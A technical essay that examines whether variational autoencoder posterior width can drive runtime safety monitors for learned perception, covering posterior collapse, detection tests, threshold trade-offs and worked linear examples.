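# Can uncertainty estimates from latent variables be trusted for safety monitoring?

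## What latent uncertainty is, and the argument for building a monitor on it

Latent uncertainty is the spread in a machine-learning model's compressed description of an input. Many models that process camera images, sensor readings or text first reduce each input x to a short list of numbers z, called the latent variable, which the model has to infer because no sensor measures it. Some models infer a probability distribution over z instead of a single value. The wider that distribution is, the more descriptions fit the input about equally well.

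Engineers who put learned models into cars, aircraft and robots need to detect unreliable outputs while the system is running. Many add a safety monitor, which scores each input and triggers an alarm or a fallback when the score passes a threshold. The width of the latent distribution is an attractive score because the model already computes it and nobody has to collect labelled examples of failure. Whether such an alarm can be trusted depends first on where the width comes from.

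### The variational autoencoder

Kingma and Welling (2013) introduced the variational autoencoder (VAE), the standard model with a latent of this kind, in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*. They assume that a two-step process generates the data. A value z comes from a fixed distribution p(z), the prior, and an input x then comes from p(x|z), the distribution of inputs given z. The prior is usually a standard normal, so the latent dimensions are independent and each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A neural network called the decoder computes p(x|z).

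Running this process backwards is hard. Bayes' rule gives the true posterior, p(z|x) = p(x|z)p(z)/p(x), but the denominator is an integral over every possible z, and nobody can compute it exactly with a neural network inside the integral. Kingma and Welling therefore train a second network, the encoder, to approximate the posterior. For each x, the encoder outputs a mean μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) for every latent dimension, which define a Gaussian q(z|x), the approximate posterior. An ordinary autoencoder returns one latent point for an input (*The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations*, 2026), whereas a VAE encoder returns a distribution of plausible latent values. The spread σ(x), often averaged over dimensions, is the posterior width, which is what people usually mean by the uncertainty of the latent.

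Training adjusts both networks together to maximise the evidence lower bound (ELBO). For any choice of q, the log-likelihood of an input splits exactly into two parts:

log p(x) = ELBO(x) + KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z|x) )

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log q − log p under q. It is zero when the two distributions coincide and positive otherwise, so the ELBO can never exceed log p(x). The leftover KL is both the looseness of the bound and the error of the encoder's approximation, a point that Kingma and Welling make in their later *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (2019). The true posterior is out of reach, but the ELBO has a second form that contains only computable terms:

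ELBO(x) = E[ log p(x|z) ] − KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z) ), with z drawn from q(z|x)

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. Training samples a z from the encoder's distribution, decodes it, and scores how probable the original input is under the decoder's output distribution. With a Gaussian decoder, this penalizes squared error. The second term penalizes differences between the encoder's distribution and the prior.

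For a Gaussian encoder and a standard normal prior the charge has a simple formula. In one dimension, log q(z) − log p(z) equals −log σ − (z − μ)²/2σ² + z²/2. Under q, the average of (z − μ)² is σ² and the average of z² is μ² + σ². Substituting these and adding up the independent dimensions gives

KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z) ) = ½ Σⱼ ( μⱼ² + σⱼ² − 1 − log σⱼ² )

Muñoz and Ramele (2026), in *KL Divergence Between Gaussians*, derive the divergence between any two Gaussians and recover this formula as a special case. A dimension with μ = 0 and σ = 1 has a divergence of 0. Narrowing σ to 0.1 raises the divergence to 1.81, and moving the mean to 3 adds another 4.5.

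The two terms of the ELBO therefore push σ in opposite directions. A wide posterior gives the decoder a noisy z, which worsens reconstruction, while a narrow one increases the KL term. Training settles on a narrow posterior only in dimensions where precision improves reconstruction by more than it increases the KL term. Designers can shift this balance by multiplying the KL term by a weight β. If precision doesn't improve reconstruction enough in any dimension to offset the KL increase, the result can be posterior collapse, in which q(z|x) equals the prior for every input. *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analyses this state.

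### What the width ought to express

The argument for treating a posterior's width as uncertainty comes from Bayes' rule. A posterior combines the prior with the evidence in the input, and its width measures the uncertainty that remains. Catoni, Martos and colleagues (2024), in *Remedying Uncertainty Representations in Visual Inference Through Explaining-Away Variational Autoencoders*, turn this into requirements that can be tested on images. At zero contrast an image carries no information, so the posterior should equal the prior. As contrast rises, the posterior should move away from the prior and its variance should shrink, while the posterior means of different images should spread apart.

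These requirements concern how much an input reveals. They do not mention how much the model has learned, and the literature keeps the two apart. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity or noise in the input itself, and more training data would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, and more training data would reduce it. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), which deals with robot controllers that turn images and written instructions into movements, defines the split through the model's parameters θ. The training data D leave many parameter settings plausible, with a distribution p(θ|D) over them. For a prediction y, a common way to write the split uses entropy H, a measure of how spread out a distribution is:

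H[ p(y|x, D) ] = average over θ of H[ p(y|x, θ) ] + I( y; θ | x, D )

The average is the aleatoric part. The last term, the mutual information between the prediction and the parameters, is the epistemic part, and it grows as the plausible models' predictions differ more. For example, if two equally plausible models both give "yes" a probability of one half on a yes-or-no question, the combined prediction is one half and all of the uncertainty is aleatoric. If one model gives "yes" a probability of 1 and the other gives it 0, the combined prediction is still one half, but all of the uncertainty is epistemic.

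A trained VAE normally has one setting of its parameters, and its σ(x) describes uncertainty about z under that setting. It does not measure disagreement between plausible models, which ensembles (sets of separately trained models) are designed to estimate. The formula alone therefore does not make posterior width a measure of epistemic uncertainty. A trained encoder might still produce wide posteriors where its training data were sparse, but this has to be tested experimentally.

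The difference affects what an operator should do. *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) describes epistemic uncertainty as how poorly the training data support a situation, and names two sensible reactions, which are to ask a human for help or to collect more demonstrations of that situation. More demonstrations would not help if the camera image is too dark.

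### From width to a confidence number

One published system turns width directly into confidence. Alege (2026), in *I Know What I Don't Know*, describes a system that judges, for example, a company's tax compliance as low, medium or high from several documents. An encoder maps each document to a Gaussian over 64 latent dimensions, and the document's credibility is

w = 1 / (1 + mean σ)

In Alege's worked example, which uses illustrative values, an audit report has a mean σ of 0.105, which gives a credibility of about 0.90 (the paper prints 0.89). The system multiplies the credibility by a second penalty on mean σ and uses the product as an exponent on the label probabilities that the document supports. A wide posterior flattens those probabilities, so the document counts for less in the final judgement.

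The formula is easy to compute, but it is also easy to read too much into its values. The credibility w approaches 1 as σ approaches 0, and it equals 0.5 when σ = 1, the width of the prior. A document from which the encoder has extracted nothing therefore still gets a credibility of 0.5. The formula also doesn't ensure that predictions with a credibility of 0.90 are right 90% of the time. Unlike a standard VAE's decoder, this one predicts the label instead of reconstructing the document, so training rewards a narrow posterior only where precision helps predict the label.

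Alege also varied the strength of the second penalty on 135 synthetic test companies. Accuracy stayed between 96.3 and 98.5 percent, a difference of three companies, but expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, rose from 1.5 percent at the weakest setting to 61.1 percent at the strongest. Giving width more influence therefore made the confidence figures less reliable in this test. The result does not settle whether the widths rank the documents correctly, because a heavy penalty discounts every document and would make the system underconfident even if the ranking were perfect.

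Alege calls the posterior variance epistemic but attributes high variance to ambiguous or contradictory evidence, which the usual definition treats as a source of aleatoric uncertainty. The companion paper, *Theoretical Foundations of Latent Posterior Factors* (2026), separates the two in its advice. High epistemic uncertainty with low aleatoric uncertainty indicates that more evidence will help, while the reverse indicates that the question itself is ambiguous. A monitor that cannot distinguish these cases can still raise an alarm, but the operator will not know which remedy to try.

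### Other scores from the same model

Width is one of several quantities that a monitor could read from a latent model.

| Quantity | How a monitor computes it | What triggers the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior width | Average of σ(x) over the latent dimensions | A wide posterior |
| KL from the prior | The closed-form sum over μ(x) and σ(x) | A large value |
| Reconstruction error | Difference between x and the decoder's output | A poor reconstruction |
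| Likelihood | An estimate of log p(x), for instance the ELBO | A low value |
| Distance to training embeddings | Distance from the model's internal representation of x to those of the training inputs | No training input nearby |

All five are in use or under study. Ramakrishna, Rahiminasab and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Latent Space of β-VAE for Cyber-Physical Systems*, use the KL divergence from the prior to monitor a simulated car. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, list reconstruction error, outliers in latent space, distance to the nearest training examples and Mahalanobis distance among the established methods. Mahalanobis distance scales each direction by how much the training data vary along it. *SentryVLA* (2026) applies it to the internal representation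 of a robot controller.

These scores are not interchangeable, so "latent uncertainty is high" is too vague to specify a monitor. An input with μ = 0 and σ = 1 in every dimension has a posterior as wide as the prior, but the KL formula gives zero, so the input would trigger an alarm on width and not one on KL. An input with μ = 3 and σ = 0.1 has a very narrow posterior and a KL of about 6.3 per dimension, so it would trigger only the KL alarm.

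### Thresholds and the two kinds of error

A monitor consists of a score s(x), a threshold τ and a response. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, consider monitors that either raise an alert or do nothing, which leaves the response to the rest of the system. Ramakrishna and colleagues propose switching a car to a controller that reads radar or lidar instead of a camera. In *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, the most uncertain situations go to a more capable supervisor policy, which stands in for a human.

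Such a monitor's false alarm rate is the share of acceptable inputs that it flags, and its miss rate is the share of hazards that it does not flag. Misses make the system less safe, and false alarms reduce its availability, meaning its ability to do its job. Raising τ lowers the false alarm rate and raises the miss rate, so neither rate means much alone. For example, a monitor that flags every input has a miss rate of zero but is useless. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) therefore aims for a monitor that triggers with high probability when perception fails and avoids too many false alarms in practice.

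The trade-off between missed hazards and false alarms is harder when hazards are rare. Suppose 100 of a camera's 100,000 frames show hazards, and a monitor has a false alarm rate of 1 percent and a miss rate of 20 percent. It catches 80 of the hazards and raises 999 false alarms, so about one alarm in thirteen is real.

Researchers often summarise a score by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen target input scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. For example, if three hazards score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 and four ordinary inputs score 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, the hazard scores higher in ten of the twelve possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. A monitor that flags scores above 0.55 raises no false alarms but misses one of the three hazards. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 catches all three but also flags half of the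 ordinary inputs. The AUROC is the same at both thresholds, so it is useful for comparing scores but not sufficient for deploying one. It also depends on the target. A score that separates novel inputs from familiar ones with an AUROC of 0.95 may do much worse at separating hazards from acceptable inputs.

### Ambiguity, novelty and hazard

Discussions of uncertainty run together three properties of an input that a monitor's designer has to keep apart.

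An input is ambiguous when it does not determine the answer. In the near-zero-contrast image of Catoni and colleagues, for example, the detail is absent from the pixels, so even a model trained on ten times as much data could not recover it.

An input is novel, or out-of-distribution (OOD), when it comes from a different distribution from the training data. Ramakrishna and colleagues trained a steering network on two simulated driving scenes, then tested it in heavier rain than either scene contained. The network's steering predictions went wrong and the car hit a side wall. Novelty depends on the training set, so the same rain would not have been novel to a network trained on rain that heavy.

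A hazard is an input or situation in which letting the system proceed would cause harm. Guerin and colleagues point out that a car's failure to detect a pedestrian on the sidewalk is less dangerous than other detection errors. The same failure with the pedestrian in the car's path is a hazard, even if the scene is clear, sunlit and similar to thousands in the training set. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) separately tests whether a monitor intervenes only when a misperception is hazardous.

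A novel input can be hazardous, as it was in the rain, but it can also be harmless, as an unfamiliar sculpture beside the road usually is.

### The argument in four premises

The argument for an alarm based on latent uncertainty requires four premises to link a number inside the encoder to a hazard in the world.

1. The latent depends on the input.
2. Its uncertainty rises on unfamiliar inputs.
3. Unfamiliar inputs are the ones that matter for safety.
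4. Designers can set a threshold with known error rates.

If all four premises hold, operators can trust an alarm based on latent uncertainty. Each premise is an empirical claim about a particular model and its surroundings, and could be false.

The argument assumes that the latent depends on the input, but the ELBO permits encoders for which this is false. An engineer can check by running held-out inputs through the encoder. If μ(x) and σ(x) are the same for every input, with a KL near zero in every dimension, the assumption fails and no score computed from them can work. The failure can also be partial, with μ(x) varying between inputs while σ(x) hardly changes. The latent is then informative, but its width varies too little to be useful for an alarm.

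The ELBO does not guarantee that uncertainty rises on unfamiliar inputs, because training evaluates it only on training inputs and puts no direct constraint on σ(x) elsewhere. The premise is still intuitive, since an encoder that extracts no usable information from an input should fall back on the prior, which is wide. We can test it by measuring how well posterior width separates novel data from familiar data. An AUROC near 0.5 would refute the premise for that kind of novelty. An AUROC below 0.5 would be worse, because the encoder would then tend to give narrower posteriors to novel inputs than to familiar ones.

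Dario and colleagues justify novelty detection in general by observing that neural networks tend to perform well on data like their training data and worse on other data. The same observation supports the premise that unfamiliar inputs are more dangerous. Finding many hazards among familiar inputs would count against this premise, as would finding many novel inputs that the system handles safely. If many hazards are familiar, even a monitor that is excellent at detecting novelty can miss a large share of them. Suppose it flags 90 percent of novel inputs and 5 percent of familiar ones, and that 60 percent of hazards are novel. If novel and familiar hazards trigger the alarm at the same rates as other novel and familiar inputs, the monitor misses 44 percent of hazards.

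A threshold has known error rates only if rates measured on past examples carry over to future ones. Formal methods for choosing a threshold, such as conformal calibration, which uses the ranked scores of held-out examples, also rest on assumptions about how those examples relate to later inputs. A threshold that gives 1 percent false alarms in testing and 10 percent on the road would refute the claim that its error rates are known. So would a lack of recorded hazards, because without them nobody can estimate the miss rate. Guerin and colleagues also warn that the same monitoring method may perform differently with another model or in another application.

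## Posterior collapse: when the latent ignores its input

The first premise, that the latent depends on the input, fails completely under posterior collapse. The encoder then maps a pedestrian, an empty road and a blank image to the same distribution over z, the prior. VAE training often ends this way, and researchers still disagree about how much each cause contributes.

### What counts as collapse

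A VAE has two posteriors, and either can collapse. He, Spokoyny and colleagues (2019), in *Lagging Inference Networks and Posterior Collapse in Variational Autoencoders*, give each case its own name. Model collapse means that the true posterior p(z|x), which follows from the prior and the decoder by Bayes' rule, equals the prior. Inference collapse means that the encoder's q(z|x) equals the prior for every x. Posterior collapse in their strict sense is a local optimum of the ELBO at which both have happened:

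q(z|x) = p(z|x) = p(z) for every x

He et al. use the two partial terms for states in the middle of training, but the distinction also helps when repairing a finished monitor. Under inference collapse alone, the decoder still responds to z, so a better encoder would recover the missing information. Wang, Blei and Cunningham (2023), in *Posterior Collapse and Latent Variable Non-identifiability*, note that this kind of collapse can happen when the family of distributions available to the encoder is too restrictive. Under model collapse, a better encoder would not help, because even a perfect one would output the prior. A width alarm uses only q(z|x), so inference collapse is enough to disable it.

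Collapse can also affect only some latent dimensions. *The Usual Suspects?* (Dai, Wang and Wipf, 2019) distinguishes five types of collapse, one of which is benign. In that type, dimensions that reconstruction does not need match the prior, while the others have variances near zero and informative means. If data vary in 20 independent ways and the latent has 200 dimensions, 180 of them should match the prior. A report that a VAE "has collapsed" is therefore hard to interpret without the number of dimensions involved.

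Three other conditions can be mistaken for collapse. Widths that shrink towards zero are the opposite of collapse, since a dimension with σ = 0.01 fixes z almost exactly, while a collapsed one has σ = 1. If the widths are constant but the means vary with the input, the means still carry information, so the latent has not collapsed. Posterior contraction is the narrowing of a distribution over model parameters as training data accumulate, and does not describe z.

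### A model small enough to solve

The smallest VAE-like model has one data dimension and one latent dimension:

x = wz + noise

Here z comes from a standard normal prior and the noise is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance s². The designer fixes s², and training chooses w. Under this model x is Gaussian with variance w² + s². If the data have mean 0 and variance v, the average log-likelihood is

−½ log( 2π(w² + s²) ) − v / ( 2(w² + s²) )

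This expression peaks where w² + s² = v. When s² is smaller than v, the solution is w² = v − s². When s² is larger than v, no real w reaches the peak, and the expression only falls as w² grows, so the best choice is w = 0. Bayes' rule gives the posterior for any w:

mean = wx / (w² + s²),  variance = s² / (w² + s²)

A Gaussian encoder can match this posterior exactly, so maximising the ELBO leads to the same w.

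If the data variance is 4 and the noise variance is 1, the optimum has w² = 3 and the posterior variance is 1/4, so σ = 0.5. An input of x = 2 then gives a posterior mean of about 0.87. If the noise variance is 5 instead, the optimum is w = 0, the posterior mean is 0 for every x, and the posterior variance is 1, the same as the prior's. This happens even though training worked correctly, because the noise variance already exceeds the data variance and any dependence on z would make the fit worse.

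In this example, the average KL from the prior is ½ log(4/s²) for s² below 4 and zero for s² of 4 or more. It is 0.69 at s² = 1 and 0.14 at s² = 3. The information in the latent decreases continuously, and the curve has a kink at s² = 4, where the posterior collapses.

*Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse* (Lucas, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) solves the version with many dimensions, which is equivalent to probabilistic principal component analysis. The eigenvalues λ of the data's covariance matrix are the variances along its principal directions. At the optimum, each latent dimension follows one direction and has posterior variance s²/λ, where s² is the noise variance, unless λ is at or below s², in which case the dimension collapses. With eigenvalues of 4, 2 and 0.5 and a noise variance of 1, the posterior variances are 0.25, 0.5 and 1, so the third dimension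 carries no information about the input. Lucas and colleagues also proved that the linear model's ELBO has no local maxima beyond those of the likelihood itself, so the ELBO's KL term, which many researchers blame for collapse, cannot be the only cause.

### A collapse threshold for nonlinear models

Li and colleagues extend the threshold to VAEs whose encoder and decoder are neural networks. For Gaussian decoders of any architecture, their criterion predicts full collapse when the decoder variance s² exceeds λ, the largest eigenvalue of the data covariance. The example with a noise variance of 5 and a data variance of 4 is the one-dimensional case. Multiplying the KL term by β changes the criterion to βs² > λ.

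They tested it on three datasets:

| Data | Networks | Predicted collapse point |
|---|---|---|
| 256,000 synthetic Gaussian samples with 8 dimensions | Fully connected, 4 latent dimensions | s² = 1 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, in greyscale at 8 × 8 pixels | Fully connected, 8 latent dimensions | s² ≈ 23.78 |
| Fashion-MNIST images of clothing | Convolutional, 8 latent dimensions, s² = 1 | β ≈ 22.15 |

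In all three, the KL fell to zero and the average posterior variances rose to 1 at about the predicted point. They call this a phase transition because the derivatives of the KL jump there, as the slope does at the kink in the one-dimensional example.

An engineer can compute the largest eigenvalue before training, so the criterion is easy to check. Doing so can catch a decoder variance that is too large for the scale of the data. Lucas and colleagues observe that many public VAE implementations fix this variance at 1. That is far below the largest eigenvalue of 23.78, but dividing the pixel values by 10 would divide every eigenvalue by 100. The largest would then be 0.24, and the criterion would predict full collapse for the same images and code.

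The criterion only describes behaviour near the collapsed solution, because Li and colleagues analysed small changes to that solution. Above the threshold, every small change lowers the ELBO, so training that reaches the collapsed solution tends to stay there. Below it, some small change raises the ELBO, so training can move away from the collapsed solution. Neither result rules out a better solution far away. Yacoby, Pan and Doshi-Velez (2020), in *Failure Modes of Variational Autoencoders and Their Effects on Downstream Tasks*, argue that collapse cannot be the global optimum on non-Gaussian data if the decoder is fully flexible, because a collapsed decoder can only produce Gaussian noise around one mean. Their argument assumes that the model can reproduce the data distribution, but a badly chosen fixed noise variance can prevent this.

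When some inputs are rare, the collapsed solution can be locally stable even though an informative one has a much higher ELBO. Suppose 999 inputs in 1,000 equal 0 and the rest are split evenly between +100 and −100. The data variance is 10, so the collapsed solution is locally stable with a noise variance of 11. In the informative solution, the decoder outputs 100 when z is above 6, −100 when z is below −6, and 0 otherwise. The encoder maps common inputs to the prior and rare ones to Gaussians with μ = ±8 and σ = 0.5. For each rare input, this raises the KL term by about 32 and lowers the reconstruction loss by about 454, while the loss on common inputs barely changes. However, no sequence of small improvements leads from the collapsed solution to this one.

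The covariance criterion also covers only complete collapse. Li (2026), in *Residual spectral instabilities in representation learning*, studied what happens before complete collapse, using synthetic data with eight dimensions and a latent with four. As the decoder variance increased, the latent dimensions collapsed one at a time. Whether an idle dimension can become useful again depends on the variation that the active dimensions leave unexplained, and Li derives a threshold from the spectrum of that residual. In a linear model the threshold is the next eigenvalue of the data covariance, but in a nonlinear model it depends on what the trained network has already encoded, so nobody can calculate it from the data alone.

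### Causes other than decoder noise

A strong decoder can make the latent unnecessary. An autoregressive decoder, such as one that writes a sentence by predicting each word from the words before it, can in principle fit the data without z. *Mutual Information Constraints for Monte-Carlo Objectives to Prevent Posterior Collapse* (Melis, György and Blunsom, 2020) explains that the reconstruction term is then log p(x) whatever the encoder does, so the encoder can output the prior and bring the KL to zero without worsening reconstruction. If a decoder instead treats pixels as independent once z is known, only z can account for correlations between them, which the paper gives as the reason collapse is less common in image models. By the same logic, collapse is a greater concern for a monitor built on a text model, or on a video model that sees the previous frames, than for one built on a plain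 image VAE.

Wang and colleagues prove that the true posterior collapses if and only if the latent is non-identifiable, meaning that p(x|z) is the same for every z. If p(x|z) is constant in z, it cancels out of Bayes' rule and leaves p(z|x) = p(z). Conversely, if the posterior equals the prior, p(x|z) cannot vary with z. The theorem is close to a restatement of the definition of model collapse, but it shows that collapse can occur with exact inference and without any neural network, so improving the encoder or the optimiser will not always prevent it.

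They illustrate this with 5,000 points from two well-separated clusters and a model whose latent is a cluster label. One setting of the parameters ties each label to one cluster. Another uses a flexible network to make both labels produce the whole dataset. The two settings have the same likelihood, but the posterior carries information only in the first. The one-dimensional example has the same ambiguity if training also chooses s². Every combination with w² + s² = 4 fits equally well, including w = 0, so the likelihood doesn't determine whether the latent is informative or how wide its posterior is.

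Training dynamics can produce collapse even when a better solution exists. He et al. trained a VAE with a single latent dimension on synthetic text and followed 500 validation examples. At the start, z and x were nearly independent under both the true posterior and the encoder's approximation of it. The true posterior then began to vary between examples, because using z improved the likelihood, but the encoder still gave every example nearly the same mean. The ELBO penalizes mismatch between the two posteriors, which pulled the true posterior back to the prior. Dai et al. add that training can get stuck in bad local optima. They proved that even a slightly nonlinear decoder can have a fully collapsed local optimum on data that it could reconstruct perfectly.

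Conditional VAEs have an additional cause of collapse, because their decoder receives a second input, called the condition, alongside z. *Beyond Vanilla Variational Autoencoders* (Dang, Tran and colleagues, 2023) shows that in the linear case, the latent has to encode only what the condition leaves unexplained about the output, so a stronger correlation between the two causes more collapse. If they are identical, every dimension collapses. The paper also tests this on nonlinear models that complete a handwritten digit from its bottom-left quadrant. By its measure, the quadrant leaves the least unexplained for the digit 1 and the most for the digit 7, and the models for 1 had the most collapsed dimensions. A robot model that predicts the next camera frame from the current one could have the same problem, because consecutive frames are nearly identical.

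Hierarchical VAEs stack several latents, and the upper ones can collapse while the lowest stays informative. In the two-level linear model of Dang and colleagues, the upper latent collapses less when the top KL term has a smaller weight or the KL term between the levels has a larger one. They conjecture that when one level collapses completely, the levels above it become inactive too. An engineer who reads uncertainty from the top latent may therefore get a value that doesn't depend on the input.

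### What a collapsed latent reports

A fully collapsed encoder outputs σ = 1 in every dimension for every input, so the monitor always reports complete uncertainty. This is underconfident for a clear image, though it happens to be correct for a blank one. The monitor fails because it cannot distinguish between inputs, even though it is not overconfident. Its AUROC is 0.5 for any target. A threshold on σ flags every input if it is below 1 and none if it is above 1.

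Collapse is more dangerous when an engineer sets the threshold from data than when the monitor flags everything, because the failure is harder to notice. In a trained network the widths are rarely exactly 1, and they may fluctuate in the third or fourth decimal place. Setting the threshold at the 99th percentile of the widths on ordinary inputs gives the intended false alarm rate of 1 percent. But if the fluctuations are unrelated to danger, the monitor also misses 99 percent of hazards, and a test that measures only false alarms would not detect this.

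With the same latent, an alarm on high KL would never trigger, and Alege's credibility formula would always return 0.5. A strong decoder can still make confident predictions without z, even though the latent is as wide as the prior.

When only some dimensions collapse, averaging σ over all of them hides most of the variation in the active ones. Suppose 60 of 64 dimensions have collapsed to σ = 1, and the other four have σ = 0.1 for a clear document and σ = 0.5 for an ambiguous one. The mean widths are 0.944 and 0.969, which Alege's formula turns into credibilities of 0.514 and 0.508. The fivefold difference in the active dimensions almost disappears. Averaging over those four dimensions alone would preserve it.

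### How to detect collapse

Lucas and colleagues turned the basic check, the KL of each dimension on held-out inputs, into a definition with two tolerances. A dimension has collapsed if its KL is below ε for at least a share 1 − δ of inputs. They set both ε and δ to 0.01 in their main comparison, which used VAEs with 200 latent dimensions on MNIST digits and 500 on CelebA photographs of faces. Training adjusted the decoder variance along with the networks, starting from different values:

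| Starting decoder variance | MNIST: dimensions collapsed | MNIST: ELBO | CelebA: dimensions collapsed | CelebA: ELBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 74% | −1,022 | 53% | −51,110 |
| 1 | 48% | −1,011 | 55% | −50,631 |
| 0.1 | 29% | −1,025 | 29% | −50,647 |
| 0.01 | 23% | −1,031 | 6% | −51,285 |
| 0.001 | 27% | −1,039 | 0% | −51,695 |

On both datasets, the model with the best ELBO had about half of its dimensions collapsed, which fits the view of Dai and colleagues that some collapse is healthy. The amount of collapse also varied greatly with the starting value of the learned variance, even though on MNIST the variance always ended between about 1.2 and 1.3. Two training runs with the same architecture can therefore end up with very different numbers of usable latent dimensions, so an engineer has to check each trained model.

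A low KL in every dimension reveals collapse to the prior, but a high KL does not prove that the latent is informative. Imagine an encoder that outputs μ = 3 and σ = 0.1 for every input. Its KL is about 6.3 per dimension, yet it cannot tell any two inputs apart. Counting active units, the dimensions whose mean μ(x) varies noticeably across inputs, catches this case. So does the mutual information between x and z, which He and colleagues compute as

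I = average over x of KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z) ) − KL( q(z) ‖ p(z) )

where q(z) is the average of q(z|x) over the dataset. For the constant encoder both terms are 6.3 and the difference is zero. In the linear example with a noise variance of 1, q(z) equals the prior, so the second term vanishes and the mutual information is the full 0.69. He and colleagues warn that their sampling estimate of this quantity is biased, so a small positive value is weak evidence.

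*A Testable Certificate for Constant Collapse in Teacher-Guided VAEs* (Zhang, Peng and Zhang, 2026) proposes a stricter test. It uses a fixed "teacher" that gives each input a probability of belonging to each cluster, and trains a small reader to predict those probabilities from z alone. If z were constant, the reader's output would be too, and its best output would be the average of the teacher's probabilities across inputs. The loss would then equal the mutual information between the inputs and the teacher's clusters. For example, if the teacher puts half of the inputs in one cluster and half in another with certainty, a reader with constant output has a loss of at least log 2, or about 0.69, so if a reader's loss is 0.2, z must vary.

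In one of their CIFAR-100 runs, the model passed with a reader loss of 0.04 against a threshold of 0.69. A run without the loss term that aligns reader and teacher failed, with a loss of 4.61 against a threshold of 0.64. Restarting from that failed model with the term restored reduced the loss to 0.06. The failures are harder to interpret than the passes because the runs without the alignment term also lacked the signal that trains the reader. In a follow-up in *RST*, Zhang, Peng and Zhang (2026) state that a failed test is inconclusive. They also report encoders that failed with a predetermined reader, even though a newly trained reader could recover the teacher's information from them. A pass proves that the latent varies with the input in at least one respect, which may be unrelated to danger.

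### How to prevent collapse

Most remedies weaken the KL term. KL annealing starts training with a weight of 0 on that term and raises it to 1, so the decoder learns to use z before the full penalty applies. Lucas and colleagues found that the posterior typically collapses again once ordinary training resumes. The linear example would suggest this result, because if the collapsed solution is the optimum, annealing only delays collapse. A permanently lower β or a smaller decoder variance changes the optimum itself.

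Free bits ignores the KL of a dimension while it is below a set floor, so the dimension can carry a small amount of information without a penalty. Lucas and colleagues cite reports that free bits makes training less stable. They also describe delta-VAEs, which constrain the prior and the encoder's distributions so that the two can never be equal. Both methods put a minimum on the KL, but a latent can meet that minimum without carrying any information about the input. For example, an encoder with μ = 0 and σ = 0.4 for every input has a KL of about 0.5 per dimension, even though its output distribution never changes with the input.

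Other remedies target a particular cause. He and colleagues address a lagging encoder by updating it repeatedly before each decoder update. They stop these extra updates when the mutual information stops rising, usually within five epochs, and the resulting models avoided collapse on text and image benchmarks. Wang and colleagues address non-identifiability by building decoders in which different values of z always produce different distributions of x, which makes exact collapse impossible. This guarantee does not set a minimum size for the differences, so a latent could still be nearly uninformative. Melis and colleagues describe work that addresses strong decoders by restricting how much of the preceding text they can see.

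Dang and colleagues found that fixing the encoder's variance can also prevent collapse. They trained two linear VAEs on MNIST, each with five latent dimensions. Three dimensions collapsed in the model that learned the variance, and none collapsed in the model that fixed it at 1. Fixing the variance keeps the latent informative, but it also makes σ the same for every input, so σ can't be used for a width alarm.

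### Why an informative latent can have an uninformative width

The problem also occurs in the linear example, which has no such restriction. With a data variance of 4 and a noise variance of 1, the latent is informative, but its posterior variance, s²/(w² + s²), does not depend on x. Inputs of 2 and 200 have posterior means of 0.87 and 87, but both have σ = 0.5. Dang and colleagues prove that giving a linear VAE a separate adjustable variance for each input makes no difference, because the training problem is equivalent to one with a single shared variance.

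The width in that model reflects the decoder's noise variance. For the same data, noise variances of 1, 2 and 3 give widths of σ = 0.5, 0.71 and 0.87. If a designer had fixed the noise variance by hand, that choice would largely determine the reported uncertainty.

Most tests for collapse miss a variance that ignores the input, because they examine the mean or the whole posterior. In *RST*, Zhang and colleagues apply their main certificate to the encoder's mean and note that a constant variance is not by itself a collapse of the representation. To certify the variance, they propose a separate test on log σ²(x), with a teacher that encodes something related to uncertainty, such as occlusion or noise. A combined test on mean and variance is not enough, because it can pass when only one of them varies. They tried the variance test only in a small check on CIFAR-10, where a constant log-variance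 scored 0 and one constructed to match the teacher scored 2.73.

Nonlinear encoders can vary σ(x) from input to input, but they may give wide posteriors to common inputs rather than rare ones. In the example with rare values of ±100, the informative solution gives the rare inputs σ = 0.5 and the common ones σ = 1. An alarm on wide posteriors would flag the 999 common inputs and miss the rare one.

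## Posterior width: does it grow on unfamiliar inputs?

A latent that has not collapsed carries information about its input, but its posterior width can signal novelty only if the posterior is wider on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones. In a linear model it is not, even with exact inference. Standard image VAEs have also failed most experimental tests of this property, although in some newer models the width closely tracks how ambiguous an input is.

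### Exact inference can miss extreme inputs

If the data in the linear model x = wz + noise have two dimensions, an input can be novel in two ways. Suppose the data have mean 0, variance 4 on the first axis and 1 on the second, and no correlation between the axes. The model has one latent and a noise variance s² of 1 on both axes. The best fit is w = (√3, 0), which reproduces the data's variances exactly: 3 + 1 on the first axis and 0 + 1 on the second. The latent therefore describes position along the first axis, and the model treats all variation on the second axis as noise.

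Bayes' rule gives the exact posterior for any input x = (x₁, x₂):

mean = √3 x₁ / 4,  variance = 1 / (1 + w·w/s²) = 1/4

In the variance, the 1 is the prior's precision (inverse variance), and w·w/s² = 3 is the precision an observation adds. As in one dimension, the added precision does not depend on the value observed.

| Input | Distance from the data mean | Posterior mean | Posterior width σ |
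|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0), typical | 1 standard deviation | 0.87 | 0.5 |
| (20, 0), novel | 10 standard deviations | 8.66 | 0.5 |
| (0, 20), novel | 20 standard deviations | 0 | 0.5 |

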